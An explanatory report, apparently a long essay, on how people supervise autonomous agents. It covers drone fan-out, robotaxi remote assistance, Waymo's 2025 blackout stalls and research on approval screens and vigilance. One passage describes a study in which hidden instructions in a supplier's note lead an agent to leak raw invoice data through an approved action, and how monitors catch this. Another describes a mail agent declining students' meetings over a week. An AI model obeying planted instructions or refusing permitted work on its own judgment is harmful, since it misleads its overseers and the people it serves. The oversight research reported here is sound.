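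American federal law does not require approval before a carmaker sells a vehicle or updates it. Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that responded badly to people directing traffic. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. Waymo could act quickly, but no federal official had to approve the new software first. California requires a modified permit for seven kinds of change, which Covington describes as ranging from the level of automation to the days of operation.

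If the fire service's planning agent uses a language model over the internet, the supplier could replace the model without the fire service knowing. The 299 test missions would then be evidence about software that is no longer in use. The fire service's contract should therefore let it keep using the version it tested and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version. Before switching to a new model, the fire service should repeat the missions with it.

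## How many agents one operator can supervise

The wildfire survey has one operator for three drones. If the fire grows, the fire service may want to fly ten drones without finding more operators who know the valley. Whether one person can supervise all ten depends on how often each drone needs help and how long that help takes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage to an acceptable standard. Researchers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

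Suppose a survey drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds, after which the operator needs 30 seconds to check its pictures and adjust its route. When the operator finishes with drone A, there are 120 seconds left before A needs attention again. That is enough time for four other drones, so the total is five:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1=\frac{120}{30}+1=5.$$

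Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds would raise the fan-out to nine, and so would halving the interaction time to 15 seconds.

Experimental estimates vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises a study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. Beyond about eight robots, each extra one brought less benefit. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 in a search-and-rescue task, rising to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. These figures imply that each robot took up about 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it.

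Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to set a universal limit on how many robots one operator can supervise, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. A figure from one task is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another.

### Why the estimate is an upper bound

The formula assumes that each drone needs attention just as the operator finishes with another. In practice, requests bunch together. Suppose the times vary randomly around averages of 120 and 30 seconds, as in the simplest queueing model. An operator with five drones would be free about 20% of the time, yet the average request would wait 37 seconds. With three drones, the average wait would fall to 14 seconds.

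Later versions of the formula, such as one by Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, count two kinds of delay as well as the interaction itself:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT+W_Q+W_A}+1.$$

Here $NT$ and $IT$ are the neglect and interaction times. $W_Q$ is the time a drone waits while the operator is busy with another, and $W_A$ is the time the operator takes to work out what the drone is doing. If a drone typically waits 20 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to understand what it is doing, the fan-out falls from five to $120/60+1=3$. The waiting time depends on the number of drones, so engineers have to measure or simulate it for each size of fleet.

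The time an operator needs to catch up after switching to another drone depends partly on the display. *FleetScape* (2026) describes awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Many control stations spread the information needed for this over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which the operator has to combine mentally at every switch.

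How an operator gives instructions also affects waiting times. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for a remote operator to help automated vehicles past road works. With all three methods, the average wait per request grew with the number of requests. The wait was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they used a method called trajectory guidance.

Even the corrected estimate leaves the operator no time to talk to the helicopter crew. It also assumes that every drone can wait safely, which is false when a drone is about to collide.

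The number of drones can also change during a flight. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones, one of which disappeared partway through. Participants reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload. When the number of drones had just fallen slightly, they tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the number had stayed the same. Larger changes removed this effect, though large increases also made participants less accurate.

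The differences were modest, and the participants were members of the public watching recordings. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. Still, the results suggest that landing one drone may not immediately relieve an overloaded operator.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The US military has tested much larger groups. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, it normally assigned at least one operator to each uncrewed aircraft. In CODE, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials were run without communications or satellite navigation. Another DARPA programme, OFFSET, aimed for groups of up to 250 air and ground robots in mock cities.

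In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the swarm commander, the person in charge of one OFFSET team's robots. In the final exercise, the commander deployed more than 100 vehicles at once, most of them drones. An algorithm used data from physiological sensors to estimate the commander's workload from five components. The estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.

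In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says she collected sensor data over about ten days and asked for ratings of workload, stress or fatigue every ten minutes. The overloads typically lasted three to five minutes and came in stressful conditions, such as a day with 29 mph winds. She asked afterwards whether the work had ever become too much to continue, and the answer was no.

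The commander chose tactics instead of steering the vehicles. Before a mission, the team built a plan from a library of tactics and could test it in simulation. During the mission, the commander could select more tactics, called "plays", and adjust them to the situation. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), software then sent each tactic to the relevant vehicles, such as suitable ones closest to its goal. Preparing a play raised the commander's workload until the play was sent, but launching the pre-mission plan hardly changed it.

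Software also handled routine problems. In the trials, for example, a drone with a low battery could call for its own replacement. The missions lasted about three hours, but a typical commercial drone's battery lasts only about 20 minutes. With 100 such drones in the air, a battery would run low every 12 seconds on average, and a commander who had to arrange each replacement would have little time for anything else.

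This is good evidence that one person can direct a large group through a mission, but weaker evidence about safety, because completing a mission does not show how many individual problems the commander missed. The commanders were trained, the exercises took place in military airspace, and the researchers who measured the workload had helped to build the system. Adams calls the results a first step and notes that American rules do not let one person monitor several drones without specific approval.

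"One person" also leaves out the people who keep the robots working. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. The commander followed the mission without directly commanding the robots, and an operator turned the plan into tactics. A health engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual robots, while a field operations officer and support staff handled the equipment.

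### Commanding a group and attending to its members

A command to a whole group takes about as long for 100 drones as for three, but individual problems become more frequent as the group grows. Suppose an operator spends six minutes an hour giving orders to the group, and each drone also needs 30 seconds of individual attention an hour. Three drones would need a minute and a half of individual attention, while 100 would need 50 minutes. With 100 drones, the operator would be busy for 56 minutes of every hour and would have almost no spare time when several drones needed help at once.

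In the valley, the operator could clear the north end for the helicopter with one order to every drone. But if drone B does not move, the operator has to find it, work out what is wrong and deal with it separately. Hunt and colleagues report that displays summarising a whole group can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

Before it flies ten drones, the fire service should therefore measure separately how long group commands take and how often a single drone needs help that a group command cannot provide. The OFFSET trials gave more encouraging results for group commands than for individual attention.

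### Who asks and who decides in a robotaxi service

Robotaxi companies share their remote staff among many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its staff do not continuously watch a car or a set of cars. The car's software sends a request when it could use more information, such as a way around an obstacle. A qualified person answers and returns to a pool to await the next request from any car. The software then decides whether to follow the advice.

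In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies developing driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. The companies described similar arrangements, with some exceptions. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's remote specialists cannot drive its trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

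The table combines these replies with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
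| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or, rarely, drive slowly | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 miles an hour onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

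Markey's report criticises the variation in these delays and Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice. For a car waiting at a junction, a tenth of a second matters much less than the time until a person is free, which the signal delays do not include. Waymo says the whole exchange takes seconds on average, and that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers.

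All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report challenges this with a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after the car's software, which was supposed to check advice from remote workers, relied on incorrect information from one of them.

None of the companies would disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders cannot calculate a fan-out for any of them. Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, though the cars were not all on the road at once. It also reported over 400,000 rides a week. With 70 assistants always on duty, Waymo has 11,760 hours of their time a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride, including time spent waiting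 for requests.

Waymo's fleet has since grown. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October, and Waymo's November recall covered 4,488. With 70 people on duty, that would be about 64 cars each. Service would not necessarily be worse, because Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. But the average request rate poorly predicts how many requests will come in when the whole fleet runs into the same problem.

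### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility company said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark, some as early as noon.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was smaller. Its cars have since crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day.

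Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights at first, although Waymo began recalling some of them at about 3 pm because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer to arrive, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or returning them to depots.

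Mission Local (2025) reported groups of two to five stalled Waymo cars at corners across the city. A little after 7 pm, Waymo announced that it was suspending service. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo classed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more as needing outside help, but in more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for heavy traffic and other causes. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

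People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. The authority also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo had told the state regulator in January of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

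The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency services. City officials said one response took almost an hour. An emergency crew blocked by a stalled car could therefore be left waiting for Waymo by the same overload that kept the car waiting.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. By then it had introduced an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces their requests for confirmation. At the hearing, Waymo described a system for prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff. It would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

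### Was the blackout foreseeable?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, called Waymo's San Francisco outage an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. In his view, the problem was Waymo's inability to help so many cars at once rather than a software malfunction, and the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when stalled cars could block far more urgent traffic. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

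Waymo emphasises the exceptional scale of the outage and the disorder already on the streets. It argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its review of the rules. Waymo's timeline partly supports Koopman, since 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. But suspending the service would not have cleared the streets at once, because every car still had to reach a depot or a parking space through the same dark junctions.

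The industry calls a car level 4 if it can reach a safe condition without human help, and level 3 if it may need a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, writes that some cars whose makers claim level 4 are arguably level 3, because they pause in moving traffic, where a human driver would not, until remote help arrives.

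Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested several possible causes, including a loss of communications and cars rejecting the advice they received. Another of his suggestions, a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, best fits Waymo's later account. He noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, helping the cars behind it first achieves nothing. A system that treats each request separately may still answer them in that order, so delays can grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain.

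In October 2025, two months before the blackout, Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, published a paper calling for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads. Their warning makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an event. They proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such an exercise could have revealed the queue even if nobody had predicted the substation fire.

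### When requests arrive together

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose a company has 70 people who can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. Its 3,000 cars each ask for help once every 30 minutes on average, which produces 100 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, more than 140 requests will arrive in only about one minute in 16,000, or once every 11 days, so the company appears to have plenty of staff.

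Then the power fails, and each car starts to ask once every 10 minutes. Now 300 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 160 a minute. The growth gradually slows because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. After $t$ minutes, the number of waiting cars is about

$$B(t)=1600\,\big(1-e^{-t/10}\big).$$

About 1,000 cars are waiting after 10 minutes, and the total levels off near 1,600. At that point, the other 1,400 cars send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. More than half the fleet is standing still, and each request waits over 11 minutes. Even if the power returned after 10 minutes, the staff would need about another 18 minutes to clear the backlog.

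The staff can handle random variation between cars, but the blackout gave every car the same reason to request help at once. This is a common-cause failure, and the later failure in Wuhan also left passengers waiting for help. A company therefore needs enough staff for requests that arrive together, and it cannot calculate that number from average demand.

In the example, keeping up with 300 requests a minute would take 150 people, more than twice the usual number, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. The company could instead take cars off the road before they get stuck. Its 70 people could support 1,400 cars through the blackout, so it would need to park the other 1,600 somewhere safe. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, add staff or move requests to another centre if necessary.

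Waymo's blackout marker reduces requests by letting one human decision replace many separate confirmations. It works like a group command in the OFFSET trials and has the same weakness if some cars face a different problem from the rest. It also lets cars cross more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark junctions that day, but the company has not disclosed how often a remote assistant's answer prevented a mistake, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety the checks added.

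In the valley, thickening smoke could make all three drones send requests for help at once. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the third drone waits a minute. The operator could first order all three to hold their positions, then deal with each in turn, as long as none is hovering in the helicopter's path.

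## Whether operators notice problems and can act on them

The operator can order all three drones to hold their positions, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Oversight works when the person sees the relevant facts, understands what they mean, has the authority and means to change what happens, and has time to act. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe similar requirements for "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons, and add that people must be able to trace responsibility afterwards.

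Oversight fails if even one condition is missing. Before drones A and B collided, the operator had a button to land them but had too little information and only four seconds to act.

### What a confirmation button achieves

Many language-model agents pause before an important action and ask a person to approve it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

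An operator who is asked to approve an agent's action can miss a problem because the request usually describes only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know where the file came from.

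The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
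| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the 95% range for that effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. They will probably do worse when only one request in a thousand is unsafe.

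The button also gives the operator little authority, because refusing a route for drone B does not send B anywhere safer. A decision that takes half a minute is too slow to prevent a collision seconds away, though it is quick enough for moving tomorrow's survey area.

Asking operators to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the operator's attention, so safety is greatest when the system asks about only some actions. Suppose the planning agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a day and ten are harmful. If the operator must approve all 1,000, gets tired and catches only four of the ten, six get through. If software instead picks out 50 calls that include eight of the harmful ones, and the operator reads those carefully and catches seven, three get through. The result depends on how tired the operator gets and how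 well the software picks out harmful calls, so the fire service would have to measure both.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about chemical and power plants. Engineers there automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that this makes the operator's remaining job harder.

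Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

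Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once after hours of watching has only minimal information.

Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an impossible task for a human operator. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator cannot repeat its calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check the computer's.

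Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators get less practice as automation improves. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

This argument draws on a range of industrial studies and does not establish how fast any particular skill fades. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

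### Lapses of vigilance

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. A more recent experiment, reported in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), came closer to the operator's job in the valley. Participants watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Each dot was supposed to turn away before reaching the object, and if one did not, the participant had to press a button to prevent a collision.

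Half of the relevant dots failed to turn in one condition, compared with 6% in the other. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes, divided into 110-second blocks. When participants often needed to act, they missed 29% of the dangerous dots in the first block and about 17% later on. When they rarely needed to act, misses rose from 40% to 76%. The figures for the second condition are imprecise because each block contained only two dangerous dots, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

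People got better at a task that kept them busy and worse at one that did not. Tiredness alone is a poor explanation for this difference, because both groups of blocks used the same display and lasted the same time. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) found that people also responded more slowly after longer waits. Its 12 participants checked a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with 8 to 92 seconds between the events they had to judge.

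### Over-reliance

An alert operator can also miss a problem because they trust the system. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. Language-model agents fail far more often, but their faulty output can look like finished work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained an error that the checks did not catch. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

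Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence gave little warning of a missed error. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Better programmers found more of the errors, but people who often used AI agents found no more than those who rarely did.

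People were briefly more alert after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly the effect fades.

### Mode confusion

Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their mode, and people lose track of which mode is active. In July 2013, a pilot landing an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but his earlier inputs had put the throttle in a mode that no longer did this. The aircraft came in too slowly and hit a sea wall, killing three people.

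Experienced crews miss such changes in simulators too. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario with several difficult automation events while a camera tracked their eyes. The pilots looked at speed, height and heading far more than at the indicators showing what the automation was doing. They frequently failed to notice automatic mode changes or to confirm that a mode they had selected was active. Sometimes they looked at the indicator without working out what it meant for the flight.

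In the valley, the operator might order drone B to hold its position. Two minutes later, B's battery runs low and B switches itself to "return". If the only sign is a small icon, the operator may keep planning around a drone that has already left. A spoken message, or a line on the map showing where B is going, would be harder to miss. The problem gets worse with several agents, because the operator has to remember each one's mode and who is commanding it.

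### What to put on the screen

More information helped in the approval experiment, but Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that showing operators everything can backfire. They ran three studies, with 12 people in each, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

The first used the agent's normal display, a long list of its steps with screenshots and summaries. Participants found it wordy and missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer.

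The second study tested shorter explanations. Participants identified only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, compared with 65% when they saw a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The sets of tasks differed, so part of the gap may be chance. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller display with highlighted evidence and links. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the old display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. However, the extra evidence also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

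The log in the approval experiment probably worked better because it came with the user's original instructions, which reviewers could compare with the action. A flowchart mostly shows that the agent worked methodically, but many agents that are wrong also work methodically. An explanation is more useful if it helps the operator tell when the agent is wrong.

The same applies to showing an agent's intentions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in the agent's plan did not lead them to trust it appropriately. A list of 40 waypoints for drone B shows what the planning agent intends, but the operator still has to work out the danger. "B will pass 40 metres below the helicopter at 14:06" states the consequence, which the operator can check against the map.

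A driving study gives some support for showing operators how uncertain a system is. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who could see how uncertain the car was about its ability to drive took over faster when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. But the display needs a reliable source. In the browser study, the checklist marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted based on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. For the drones, the age of the helicopter's last position report would be a better measure of uncertainty than the planning agent's assessment of its own plan.

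Systems that alert by exception notify the operator only when something crosses a limit. Bainbridge thought alarms were essential for rare events because people are bad at watching for them, but she pointed out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself has failed. Too many alarms at once also confuse people.

In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) draw on search and rescue and firefighting prototypes that they and others developed and evaluated with Danish and Spanish emergency services. They report that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but focus operators' attention so narrowly that they lose the overall picture. For example, an operator watching a flashing warning about one drone's battery may not see a helicopter turn.

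The emergency workers wanted drones that could operate without constant attention, but they resisted systems whose behaviour they could not explain, limit or override. The researchers' latest prototype accepts a spoken or written command, and five language-model agents divide up the work. Ordinary software calculates the positions and flies the drones. The operator sees a preview and must confirm every movement.

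Merritt and colleagues also want operators to be able to command the whole group or control a single drone. Group commands kept the large OFFSET fleets manageable. After each group order, the display could list the drones that had not carried it out, so that the operator could quickly find the ones that needed individual attention.

The paper argues for a research agenda and reports no figures on errors caught or missed, so it is a better guide to what emergency workers want than to which display is safest. The preview also adds another confirmation step, and if the operator has to confirm dozens of movements an hour, the evidence on approval fatigue applies to firefighters as well.

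### Oversight during the work or around it

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these findings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue a goal and, at the same time, follow a fast stream of unfamiliar steps and approve actions. After enough uneventful approvals, they stop thinking about them. The agent also does the work that would have kept their expertise fresh.

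Mitchell and colleagues add a risk specific to trained systems, a possible feedback loop that they have not measured. Developers may use people's approvals as a signal for further training. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next round of reviews.

The paper's remedy is to design oversight around how reviewers think. Reviewers might record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and regularly do the work unaided. They should not benefit from approving quickly. The paper concedes that users may dislike this friction.

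Others would have people exercise most of their control before and after an agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person write down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand back control. The agent works within these terms, and the person later inspects what happened and revises the terms.

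In their example, an agent manages a professor's mail and over a week declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of them turn out to be requests from students for supervision. The professor would object to this pattern but couldn't see it from any single refusal. The example also gives their best objection to Mitchell and colleagues, which is that a reviewer who is fully alert at every approval can still miss harm that builds up across approvals, and that adding enough friction to slow every decision removes the reason for having an agent.

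Mitchell and colleagues raise an equally good objection. Agents are useful because nobody has to foresee every step, but that also means nobody can write limits for every failure. Some mistakes can't be undone by the time someone reviews them. Writing good limits also takes expertise that people lose when agents do all the work. A fire chief who has not planned a survey by hand for three years may no longer know which limits matter.

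Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also exclude systems with several agents, where agents can do harm together even if each one's limits are sensible.

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include preset limits and audits among their remedies, and Baum and colleagues want a person to step in when a preset condition is met. Their practical disagreement is over whether that person will be ready. The evidence on this favours Mitchell and colleagues, since people who rarely act become slower, miss more and lose skill. But nothing they propose would let an operator prevent a collision in four seconds. The fire service has to set limits for events too fast for a person to handle, and keep its operators in practice for the cases where control returns to them.

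### AI systems that watch other AI systems

Another AI system can read every action an agent takes, at any hour, without getting bored. In the earlier example, software picked out 50 of the planning agent's 1,000 calls for the operator to read, a selection that a person could have made only by reading all 1,000.

A monitor can also connect steps that are far apart. Hossain and colleagues built one that records where each file's contents came from, using data from the software that carries out the actions rather than the agent's account of them. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe attempts that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

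The remaining violations are a problem because the operator never sees them. In the example, two of the ten harmful calls were among the 950 that the operator did not review. A second monitor might find them, but the comparison of 71 models showed that language models often make the same mistakes. A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the planning agent.

Independent checks seem to be rare, or at least rarely described. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and found that only four clearly described a validator independent of the system it checked. In some designs, the agent that acted also explains why its action was right.

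Random checks can reveal what a monitor misses, but slowly. If the operator also reads 20 of the 950 unflagged calls each day, the sample will include one of the two harmful calls about once every 24 days. Planting known errors gives a faster estimate of how much the monitor misses, as long as they resemble the real ones. Neither method works if the person reading a harmful call cannot recognise it, so an AI monitor reduces how much people have to read, but they still need to understand the work.

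### Keeping the ability to intervene

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was ruled out. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a system behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. The fire service could have the operator plan one survey a week without the planning agent and fly one drone manually along a safe stretch.

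Drills should include faults that the operator has not met before. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but unfamiliar ones train the operator to diagnose problems instead of reciting a procedure. The coding experiment suggests that drills should be frequent, because alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade within one or two tasks. It also suggests telling operators their results. Participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done, though practice may explain some of the gain.

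Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors in an agent's real output to test whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Planting the errors in recordings of past flights would avoid most of this conflict between testing reviewers and keeping their trust, and would not put false helicopters on a live map.

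Operators can use these skills only if they see failures in time. Automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If one of drone B's motors weakens, the autopilot may hold B's height by driving the others harder, until they reach their limit and B drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The autopilot could report how hard it is driving the motors as well as whether it is holding B's height.

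Staged autonomy gives people time to learn how an agent behaves. The planning agent might first suggest routes that the operator enters by hand, then send routes after approval, and later send routine ones without approval. Liu and Xu similarly suggest grading autonomy by risk, with full autonomy for routine work and a human decision for the most dangerous actions. Each step up should depend on the agent's measured performance at the step below. Someone also needs the authority to move the agent back down, and the published frameworks for coding agents did not assign that authority to anyone.

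The rules must settle in advance whose instructions take priority. At Überlingen, one crew obeyed a controller and the other obeyed TCAS. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts a similar struggle in computer operations. Agents will try to repair a fault and make it worse, and people will join only after several repairs have failed. They will then have to understand both the fault and the attempted repairs while the agents keep trying new ones. This is a software engineer's forecast, not an incident report, but it follows from letting agents call people only after their own repairs fail.

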